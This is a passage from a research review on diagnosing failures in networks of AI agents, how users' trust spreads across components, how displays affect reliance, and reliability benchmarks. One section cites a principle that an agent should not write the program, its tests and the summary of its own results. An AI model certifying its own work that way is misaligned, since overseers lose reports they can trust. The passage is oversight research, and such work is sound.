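The full trace raised step accuracy by about 13 percentage points, a large gain from better records alone. Some of the gain from metadata follows from the definition, because a method can hardly identify a failed check without information about which agent was supposed to check the others. Even with the full trace, the method named the wrong step about 70% of the time. These figures also depend on giving the method the correct answer to the original task, or whether the software had passed its tests. Without that information, step accuracy with the full trace fell to 26.1%.

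Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. Step accuracy was 8% for failures that began in the first third of a run, 19% for those in the middle third and 52% for those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that early errors, such as a bad division of the task, show up only after later steps have failed. The other two systems did not show this pattern.

### Experts who disagree

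The score also depends on how reliable the "right" answers are. Three people with experience of building such systems labelled the TraceElephant failures. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement before any discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so the labellers disagreed about the step 36% as much as they would have by chance. By a common convention, values below 0.667 are too low for even tentative conclusions, and initial agreement on the step was slightly below that threshold.

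The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, but those discussions might have ended differently. When a method names a different step from the final label, it may have misread the trace, or it may match an annotator's original answer that was later changed. The 30.3% therefore probably understates how often the method gave a defensible answer, though nobody has measured by how much.

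*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct attribution. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. The experts often disagreed about what a correct run looks like. In one illustration, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and faults a step that another analyst, who accepts starting with code, considers fine.

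Earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are, according to In and colleagues. They ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, then asked models to rank the steps too, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random guesses scored 0.31 and 0.13. These results support their conclusion better for short runs than for long ones. Their experts also had more room to disagree than TraceElephant's, because they could mark any number of steps.

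Agreement can be much higher when the question is coarser. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), people sorted failures on a software benchmark into fixed categories that separate, for example, an agent's mistakes from defects in the task. Their agreement was 0.929 on kappa, a similar measure. The best automated judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code and tests, reached 0.833 against the human labels. The home-care engineers would probably agree just as readily that the failure came from bad data and not from a scheduling mistake, but it is harder to agree on which company should have stopped the data.

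### Newer models and methods

Newer models do much better on Who&When without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On the benchmark's short traces, which average about ten language model calls, GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step 52.4% of the time and Claude Opus 5 50.8%. On the long traces, which average about 29 calls, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 39.3%. The percentages imply that the test used only 28 long traces, so the best model found the right step in 11 of them, and one more success would have added 3.6 points.

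In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model turns the trace into a graph. Each node summarises what an agent received and produced, and each link marks something faulty that a later node reused. A second model starts from a suspicious node and works backwards. Before following a link, it checks the original trace, and it moves the blame to the earlier node only if the current node's output contains the error the link describes. With Claude Opus 5, this raised step accuracy on the short traces from 46.4% to 55.2%.

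A much simpler change, grouping each agent's consecutive steps under one heading, had a larger effect on older models. It added no new information, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8% to 45.2%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it could already infer the grouping. A company that stores complete logs may therefore still get poor diagnoses if it presents the logs badly.

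EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information behind it back through the run. A language model then goes through these steps in order and notes where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether fixing each one would have prevented the failure. The main tests used GPT-4o. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, all did worse with EMFA, possibly because the prompts had been developed around GPT-4o.

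| Method | Model | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Whole log in one prompt (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Graph (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Graph (Bakish and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 24.1% |
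| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 24.6% |

Small differences between these rows mean little, since the studies used different numbers of traces and the long set has at most 58. For the strongest models, the choice of model now seems to matter more than the method. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the figures are probably somewhat out of date. All of these results come from the Who&When traces, which lack full inputs, and the same models might do considerably better if given the full inputs.

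Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the right one in 84% of the short traces. This is a loose standard for traces that average nine or ten steps, because a seven-step window covers most of the trace. In a run of a hundred steps, however, getting that close would save an engineer a lot of reading.

Small models may contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier (a probe) on the internal activations of seven small models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short traces, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that produce the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%. However, the probe learned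 from labelled examples in Who&When, the same benchmark it was tested on, so some of its success may come from patterns in the benchmark's failures.

### Failures with a planted cause

Researchers can avoid arguments about what caused a failure by causing it themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 such failures. To make each one, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, introduced one error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which used the benchmark to train and test a method, they kept only the runs where the error turned success into failure. They therefore know that the planted error made the difference and don't need a panel of experts to decide.

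Planted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined runs of an agent that plays text games. In almost every run, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. A rule that chooses the last step with any reasoning, ignoring its content, picked the correct step 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the runs and were correct 56% to 59% of the time.

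Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. They scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained models lost at most 9 points.

A second benchmark mixes planted and natural failures. A classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The natural failures came mostly from a different kind of task than the planted ones, which may explain some of the gap. Errors in a home-care service occur naturally, so a buyer should ask for the results on natural failures.

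The same problem may explain why trained methods do worse on data unlike their training data. *AgenTracer* (2026) produced a large set of labelled failures by inserting errors and by replaying failed runs with corrections. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of this set to train a small model that judges each step using the neighbouring steps and everything else the same agent did. On test runs from the same collection, the model identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3% of the time. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy was 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps.

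ASCon was more useful for guiding a larger model than on its own. When Jiang and colleagues gave its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, about double what either achieved alone. A likely reason is that ASCon often ranked the right step near the top but not first, so the larger model could choose among a few candidates.

### Re-running the failed run

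Most of these methods read a finished trace and reason about what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a trace can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the system to its state at the suspected step, change only the suspected cause, and let the run continue.

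Chen and colleagues tested a limited form of re-running. Their method picked up to three suspect steps, replayed the run to each one, altered that step's input to steer the agent away from the error, and watched the next three steps. It stopped there because many corrected runs later failed anyway for other reasons. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the method found the faulty step in about seven more of the 220 failures. Re-running could still be useful despite this small gain, because three steps are often too few to reveal whether the task would have succeeded, and the method could test only the suspects it had already picked from the trace.

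Restoring a system exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random. Copies restored with the original run's random seed (the number that starts a computer's sequence of random numbers) always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out how far the run had got in the random sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The test didn't involve a language model, and the final outcomes matched in every case, so it remains unclear how often such differences would change a diagnosis.

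Companies that rent a language model over the internet usually can't reproduce its random choices, but they can compare many runs with and without the correction. Suppose that, from the saved state, the home-care network would postpone the visit in 40% of runs with the old reading and in 10% with a current one. A single corrected run that keeps the visit is weak evidence, because the network would keep the visit 60% of the time even without the correction. After thirty runs of each version, the engineers would expect about 12 postponements with the old reading and 3 with the current one, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

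Re-running the system would be practical for the home-care service because one run takes only three model calls. The service would need to have saved the nurses' calendar and the exact version of each model, and it would have to switch off anything that sends messages to real patients. Re-running would then show that the old reading changed the outcome. It could also show that a check on the date would have changed the outcome, but not whose responsibility that check should have been.

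### Agreeing on the order of blame

Companies can decide how to assign responsibility before anything fails. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test in which one system builds a customer-support agent that then handles customers, checks for causes of failure in a fixed order. It first excludes runs in which the test software timed out or had an outage. It then attributes the failure to the builder if the support agent didn't start or lacked a rule it needed. Only if the agent had all the rules does the test attribute the failure to the agent, for example because it never asked the customer for a decisive detail. If the builder left out a rule and the agent also failed to ask, the test attributes the failure entirely to the builder.

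Such an order is a convention, and someone could reasonably prefer another one. But everybody who applies it to the same trace gets the same answer. The home-care companies might agree to look first at the timestamp check, if one was installed, then at whether the reading left the sensor with a time, and then at each later component in turn. A full record would let an engineer answer each of these questions in minutes. (Who has to pay is a separate legal matter.)

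Full records therefore weaken Premise 4, which held that users can't tell which part to trust less after a failure. An engineer with a complete trace can rule out components that handled their input properly, and can often find where the bad information entered. But records don't determine what each component was responsible for, so it is up to whoever wrote the contracts whether to blame the original error or the missed check. This may not matter much for repairs, since the service can both fix the sensor and add the check.

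Errors in automated attribution matter more if the service uses the attributions to decide which suppliers to keep. At TraceElephant's accuracy of about 66%, the service would blame the wrong component for about one failure in three. These errors might not even out over time. If the home-care network resembled Magentic-One, where the method found only 8% of the early faults, the sensor's maker would repeatedly escape blame, and companies nearer the visit list would lose contracts over faults that began with the sensor.

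## How users judge several systems at once and what helps them

A nurse who learns that the list wrongly postponed a visit has to decide what to trust less, usually without a trace or an engineer to consult. With *component-specific trust*, a failure lowers trust only in the component that failed. With *system-wide trust*, the user treats several components as one unit, so one component's failure also lowers trust in the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with system-wide trust would also lose trust in the car's other automated functions, even if they worked as well as before.

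### Experiments with one failing component

The earliest experiments found that people's trust was specific to each component. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which occasionally failed. According to Lopez and colleagues, participants' trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same.

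Later experiments on aircraft gauges mostly found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges while tracking a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid that advised whether something was wrong, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system. But Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that with only two gauges, a poor aid makes up half of the system. They report that Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one, and removed the flying task, but distrust still spread.

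Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but their rate of agreement with the aids still showed a largely system-wide pattern.

The type of error one aid makes also affects how much people depend on the others. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were perfect, and one was 70% reliable and either raised false alarms or missed real faults. Both kinds of error reduced dependence on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more. False alarms made people less willing to act when a good aid reported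 a fault and less willing to leave a gauge alone when its aid was silent.

If this carries over to home care, unnecessary visits would damage trust in the list more than postponed visits would, although postponed visits are more dangerous. Nurses would also notice unnecessary visits more often, because they would arrive to find a healthy patient.

Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the mask system and in four other devices, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 120 people about a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Trust was lower after the failure in both experiments, with effect sizes (partial η²) of 0.37 and 0.33. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings associated with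 one factor, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. These effects are large, but they probably overstate the spread of distrust because they include the drop for the failed device itself. The size of the drop also depended on the device (partial η² of 0.29 and 0.30), so participants made some distinctions between devices.

In *System Wide Trust* (2016), Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India. Distrust spread to four other devices and to the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. This happened in both countries, though Americans gave more extreme ratings. Emotion partly explained the link between the failure and the ratings. This agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that, of about a dozen personal characteristics, only how negatively someone feels when automation fails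 predicted the spread. That feeling accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the working devices on the aeroplane, and 18% in the car.

Robot swarms are closer to a network, since the robots coordinate with their neighbours. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) describe an online study in which they varied how many of a swarm's robots were degraded and controlled for how well the swarm found its targets. The more degradation people saw, the less willing they were to rely on the swarm and the worse they thought it was at finding targets. Capiola and colleagues advise designers to display the swarm's performance as well as the condition of its robots, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works.

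Lopez and colleagues tried to prevent system-wide trust by making the components seem like separate individuals. The 82 student participants used a simulated smart home that adjusted the lights in four rooms. Either one voice assistant served the whole house or each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. All the rooms worked perfectly for 12 trials. The living room's reliability fell to 60% for the next 48. Participants rated their trust in each room from 0 to 100 before and after this change.

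| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (60% reliable after) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, only trust in the living room changed significantly. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose. The difference between the groups had a partial η² of 0.17. Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because ratings changed for rooms that worked as well as before. But those ratings rose, so distrust did not spread. The three good rooms may have looked better beside a bad one. Another possibility, which Lopez and colleagues consider less likely, is that the one-voice group was correcting its trust. The good rooms never failed, so ratings around 45 were arguably too low,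 and the increase made them more accurate.

The separate voices made no significant difference to behaviour. Both groups used the living-room automation less after it became unreliable. Designers who want to change behaviour would therefore need more than separate voices.

Some AI agents also extend suspicion from one component to others. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that after one component failed, some Claude models also re-checked components that had never failed, which increased the amount of checking across the system. The suspicion lasted much longer when several failures came close together than when the same number were spread out. Comparisons between models are tentative because each condition had only five to ten samples.

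### When spreading distrust is reasonable

If components fail independently and the user knows it, distrusting the others after one fails is an error, because that failure is no evidence about them. The gauge experiments come closest to this case. Participants who had information and feedback about the aids could have learned which ones to follow, but many still treated them alike. Lopez and colleagues cite studies in which such system-wide trust led to slower responses, worse performance and unnecessary checks of reliable aids.

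It is harder to say that the imaginary airline passengers made an error, because they had no information about the other devices and the same airline presumably maintained all of them. A failed mask system is some evidence of poor maintenance, which could also affect the landing gear, but it is much weaker evidence about the co-pilot.

Shared causes can make a large difference. Suppose that two AI models use the same data feed, which is faulty on 10% of days. On those days each model errs in 40% of cases, and on other days in 2%. Before anyone sees an error, the chance that the second model will err in a given case is

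0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 5.8%.

If the first model errs, the probability that the feed is faulty rises to 0.04/0.058, or about 69%. The chance that the second model will err that day is then

0.69 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.02 ≈ 28%.

When one model's output feeds a second model, a user is right to trust the second less after the first fails, even though nobody has seen the second make a mistake. Networks of agents often have this structure. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that one agent's errors can become another agent's input without any person inspecting them, and that ChatDev and MetaGPT, two well-known systems for writing software, do little to check the meaning of what passes between stages.

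Spreading distrust can also be reasonable when the user can't tell which component failed. Suppose each of the four home-care components independently fails on 5% of runs, and any failure spoils the visit list. When the list is wrong, the probability that any given component failed on that run is 0.05/0.185, or about 27%, so the nurse should suspect all four equally. If a trace shows that the sensor failed, the probability for each of the other three returns to 5%, and the nurse no longer has reason to distrust the whole system.

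Even then, the nurse may be right to stop using the list. The gauges in the experiments worked side by side, so a pilot could ignore one and use the rest. The home-care components work in sequence, so a list that starts from a bad reading is unreliable even if the other three components work very well. Lopez and colleagues make a similar point about processing plants, where safe operation may require every subsystem to work and a designer might want operators to stop using all of them when one fails. So people can be right to stop *relying* on the whole system while their *trust* in most of its components stays high.

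This also shows a risk in the four-voices design. A company could give four assistants different names and voices but run them all on the same language model. Users would then treat them as independent, even though they are likely to share errors. Designers should show components as separate on the screen only if they can fail independently.

### What displays do to trust and to reliance

If much system-wide distrust comes from missing information, showing users the information flow should help. To test this, researchers need to measure *correct reliance*, or whether users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Trust questionnaires and agreement rates don't measure this, because a display that persuades people to accept more of everything will make them accept more wrong outputs as well as more right ones.

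Showing people an answer's sources can raise or lower their stated trust in AI. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people said they trusted a chatbot's answers significantly more when the answers had citations. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) describes a more detailed interface that splits an answer into separate claims and matches each one with claims in the source papers. It highlights supported claims and lists in red any relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts, once with this interface and once with a simpler one. They rated their trust in the language model 3.68 out of 7 with the detailed interface and 4.22 with the simpler one, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The two studies probably differ because a citation shows only that a source exists, while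 *PaperTrail* also shows what the answer left out.

Lower trust did not lead participants to edit more. The study measured reliance by how much of the draft they left unchanged, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.75 with *PaperTrail*'s detailed display and 0.73 with the simpler interface, not a significant difference. This measure doesn't distinguish good corrections from harmful ones, so the study can't show whether anyone relied on the draft more correctly. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but this relationship disappeared with *PaperTrail*.

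The best evidence that sources help comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In its experiment, clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. The model's explanations increased reliance on both. But users who noticed inconsistencies in an explanation relied less on incorrect answers.

Displays of a model's reasoning have a poorer record. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people made decisions with advice from an AI. In one phase, they also had a relevant fact about personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without any reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The reasoning moved them towards the advice in the phase when they should have had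 most reason to depart from it. When they had no extra fact, the rise was smaller, from 88.7% to 90.7%.

Clearer reasoning may not help either. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested a more readable format for a model's reasoning on mathematical word problems with 80 online participants. Participants found the format more useful and easier to use, but it made no significant difference to their stated trust, the accuracy of their judgements or how likely they were to correct the AI. The stakes were low, and a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites another study in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones persuasive.

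This difference between sources and reasoning makes sense because a source exists independently of the model and can contradict its answer. The reasoning comes from the same model as the answer, so it will often contain the same mistake in more convincing detail.

Showing users an agent's steps can help them check its work, because a step can be an action with a checkable result. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, an agent that lets users inspect, question and redirect its work at each step. Participants verified the work better than when they only reviewed a finished result. They could also change what the agent did, so the improvement may come from control as much as from visibility. By contrast, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which showing people a model's multistep workflow encouraged critical thinking but increased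 their mental load and did not improve the joint performance of human and AI.

A display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people judged whether an agent's work was correct. Among those who wrongly accepted bad work, average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 in the treatment condition and 3.64 in the baseline. The confidence interval for this effect barely excludes zero, so another study might not find it. If the effect is real, it is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

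User approval is weak evidence that a display works. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people examined passages that a tool called BLIP had selected to support a model's answers. They said BLIP showed the right amount of information 82% of the time, but one complained that a passage looked "more like a search result than provenance". The ratings concern usefulness, and people can find a display useful without making better decisions with it.

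Most of these studies tested one model answering one question, so they are only indirect evidence about networks. They partly support the strong reading of Premise 3, that users could not use the information flow even if they saw it. But the result for clickable sources and the experience with PISTA count against that reading. Users can benefit from a display if it gives them something to compare with the output. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), early builders of multi-agent systems suggested showing the messages between agents in chat-like views or flow diagrams, and stating clearly what the system can't do. These ideas are plausible, but interviews with builders can't show that they help users.

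A simple warning may not be enough to make users adjust their trust when a system gets worse. In the *CRiDiT* testbed, participants did not revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system's performance declined. A fixed warning appeared at every step where the software detected a problem, but by itself it had almost no observable effect. The researchers did not assign the stronger prompts at random, so the study can't show how well they worked. It is also unclear whether a measured figure would work better than a warning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users calibrate their trust better when they see an agent's measured reliability instead of its own statement of confidence.

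### The cost of checking

Users may also ignore a good display because checking takes too long. Over half of the *PaperTrail* participants mentioned lack of time. The researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and a new question took about 90 seconds to answer. One participant said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) base an argument about AI health information on this problem. They distinguish *nominal* traceability, where a path to the evidence exists, from *usable* traceability, where the intended user can follow and understand that path with an effort proportionate to the decision. A link to a paywalled article in a foreign language gives a patient only nominal traceability. To check a citation properly, a reader has to establish that the source exists, supports the particular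 claim, and applies to the reader's own situation. Peng and Feng suggest that when this takes too much work, people may treat the presence of citations as a "stopping cue", a reason not to look further. This would fit the finding that citations raise stated trust, but Peng and Feng offer no data of their own and present their model for others to test.

The home-care network illustrates their argument. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 entries on the visit list rest on an old reading, and that the nurse needs three minutes to check an entry. Checking all 1,000 takes 50 hours, or ten hours per error found. Now suppose that a program flags every entry whose reading is undated or more than an hour old, and that it flags 20 entries, including the five errors. The nurse can check those in an hour, or 12 minutes per error. The same trace exists in both cases, but checking is practical for a nurse with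 patients to visit only when the program flags the entries.

Peng and Feng add that checking is harder for people with less time, weaker internet access or no specialist knowledge. They conclude that institutions should organise the evidence instead of passing the work to users.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study how the cost of checking affects developers as well as users. They model a repeated game between the two groups and define trust as checking less often. This leaves out the attitude that most psychologists mean by trust, but researchers can observe how often users check. Developers offer either a safe or an unsafe system. Some users always use the system, some never do, and some check every round and stop using it after an unsafe result. Users following one of two other strategies check constantly at first, then only occasionally after a run of safe or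 unsafe results.

In one of the paper's simulations, each developer earns 4 per round from a user. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If users never check, the developer does better with an unsafe system:

safe: 4 − 0.5 = 3.5

unsafe: 4 − 0.1 = 3.9

If users check every round, the unsafe developer keeps a user for only one round out of ten and earns an average of 3.9/10 = 0.39 per round, which makes safety far more profitable.

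However, users have their own reason to stop checking once developers are safe, because further checks never change their decision. A user who checks for three rounds and then on a quarter of the remaining seven makes, on average, only 47.5% as many checks as one who checks every round, and still keeps some pressure on developers. When each check reduced a user's payoff only slightly, the simulated developers became safe and stayed safe. When each check reduced it by 0.5, the population moved back and forth between safe and unsafe periods. When the reduction was 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users then abandoned the technology.

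Bashir and colleagues conclude that wide use of safe systems requires penalties larger than the cost of safety, and that users must be able to afford occasional checks. In their equations, however, once the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, developers have no incentive to abandon safety even if no user ever checks. But if unsafe systems harm users, a state where nobody uses the technology and developers remain unsafe is also stable, so penalties alone may not end it. The model also applies the penalty automatically whenever someone uses an unsafe system. Real regulators have to discover the problem first, so the model probably understates the value of checking.

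It also has only one developer for each user. If a nurse can't tell which of four suppliers spoiled the list and abandons the whole service, the careful suppliers lose income along with the careless one. If each of the other three suppliers is independently careful 90% of the time, a fourth that pays for safety would still lose the customer about 27% of the time because of another supplier's carelessness. System-wide distrust therefore weakens each supplier's incentive to be careful, and an affordable way to locate faults would restore some of that incentive.

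### Accountable partial understanding

Even when checks take little effort, one person can't follow a large network in full. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) accepts this and asks what people should know instead. The paper concerns software security, where attackers can exploit whatever defenders fail to understand, but most of its argument also applies to accidents. Partial understanding is normal because no one understands every part of a large software system. Dykstra calls it *accountable* when it meets six conditions, which might apply to the home-care network as follows.

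| Condition | Home-care example |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The risk score is valid only for readings less than an hour old |
| Inspectable evidence | The sensor's own record of the measurement time is available |
| Assigned responsibility | A named company must reject undated readings |
| Visible residual unknowns | The list marks a patient whose reading has no known time |
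| Actionability | The nurse can phone the patient and restore the visit |
| Temporal maintenance | A change to the risk model cancels earlier approvals until someone repeats the tests |

The conditions limit what a piece of evidence can support. In one of Dykstra's examples, AI helps prepare a security update for an automated insulin pump. Tests may show that attackers can no longer exploit the flaw, but not how the pump behaves when its glucose sensor is noisy. If the manufacturer reported only that the update "passed its tests", doctors might assume the tests covered more than they did.

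Dykstra distinguishes AI systems from the human experts people have always depended on without fully understanding them. Professional duties and legal liability make human experts answerable. They also tend to admit when they are unsure, and other people have learned to read their hesitation. A language model may write "the patient is stable" in the same tone whether its evidence is an hour or a week old. Software also works faster than existing review procedures can follow, and outsiders can steer it through the documents it reads.

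Dykstra derives five design principles from the conditions. One is that an agent should not control the evidence for its own work, since an agent that writes a program, its tests and the summary of the results is only certifying its own work. Another is that different people need different views. An engineer may need the full trace, while the nurse needs to know what has changed and how to intervene. This agrees with the display experiments, in which extra detail often added work without improving decisions. The other three are to limit what agents may do, keep track of assumptions, and preserve people's ability to step in.

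If the service had recorded "less than an hour old" as an assumption and checked it, the undated reading would have appeared as an unknown before the nurse received the list, and the visit might not have been postponed. But someone would first have had to realise that the age of a reading mattered. Dykstra admits that a register of unknowns is incomplete and can't contain surprises. The proposal therefore helps most with dangers that someone has noticed but nobody has clearly taken responsibility for, as in the home-care failure. It would help less with dangers from a combination of components that nobody had thought of.

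The register could also fail if every list arrived with the same long statement of unknowns. Nurses would probably ignore it, as the participants in *CRiDiT* seem to have ignored its fixed warning. Dykstra partly anticipates this and wants unknowns to trigger action, for example by reducing what an agent may do without approval. In the home-care network, an undated reading could block the scheduling agent from postponing a visit, which would protect the nurse from this error even if she or he didn't read the register.

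Dykstra suggests two ways to test such arrangements. The first, *evidence linkage*, is whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. The second, *invalidation latency*, is how long the system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies. The home-care service could measure this latency by removing the timestamps from a test patient's readings. If it removes them at 09:00 and the list first shows a warning at 11:00, the latency is two hours. Any real visits rescheduled during a similar gap would be based on evidence that was no longer valid.

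These tests are still proposals. Dykstra describes the idea as a framework, not a finished method, and gives no results from a working system. It is also unclear who should combine the partial views held by different companies, or who should be accountable for that work. The work could be considerable, since every change to a model, prompt or data source may require someone to review the assumptions again. A small home-care service would probably have to limit this effort to decisions that could hurt someone, such as postponing a visit.

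Meeting the six conditions would not make the network reliable either. A visit list that is wrong one day in five could meet all of them if the service had measured the error rate, told the nurses what it was and made someone responsible for accepting it. The nurses would at least have a good reason to phone their patients before trusting the list.

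## Benchmarks that measure reliability

*Reliability* is how consistently a system performs over repeated runs and changed conditions. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, report only the average success rate from a single run. If a network of AI systems that produces a home-care visit list succeeds 80% of the time, nurses can't tell from that figure whether the list is always wrong for the same fifth of patients or wrong for any patient one day in five.

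### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose agent A always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and its runs are independent. A single run of a benchmark gives both about 80%, but repeated runs tell them apart. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, its *outcome consistency* is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks:

Agent A: 0.8 × (2×1 − 1)² + 0.2 × (2×0 − 1)² = 1

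Agent B: (2×0.8 − 1)² = 0.36

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks with at least three successes in five runs | 80% | 94% |

Agent A is usually easier to use. After some testing, engineers know which tasks it fails and can give those to a person. They can't predict Agent B's failures this way, so someone has to check all of its work.

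However, running agent B five times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate to 94%, while agent A would gain nothing. Majority voting only works when a program can compare the answers before anyone acts on them, so it is little use once a scheduling agent has moved a visit. Consistency is also not enough by itself, because an agent that fails every task every time has a consistency score of 1.

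### Twelve measures in four groups

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper from Princeton University, takes its framework from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four dimensions. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and *robustness* is whether it copes with changed conditions. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

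The paper defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores among 15 models in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between the mixes of actions in two runs | 0.77–0.90 |
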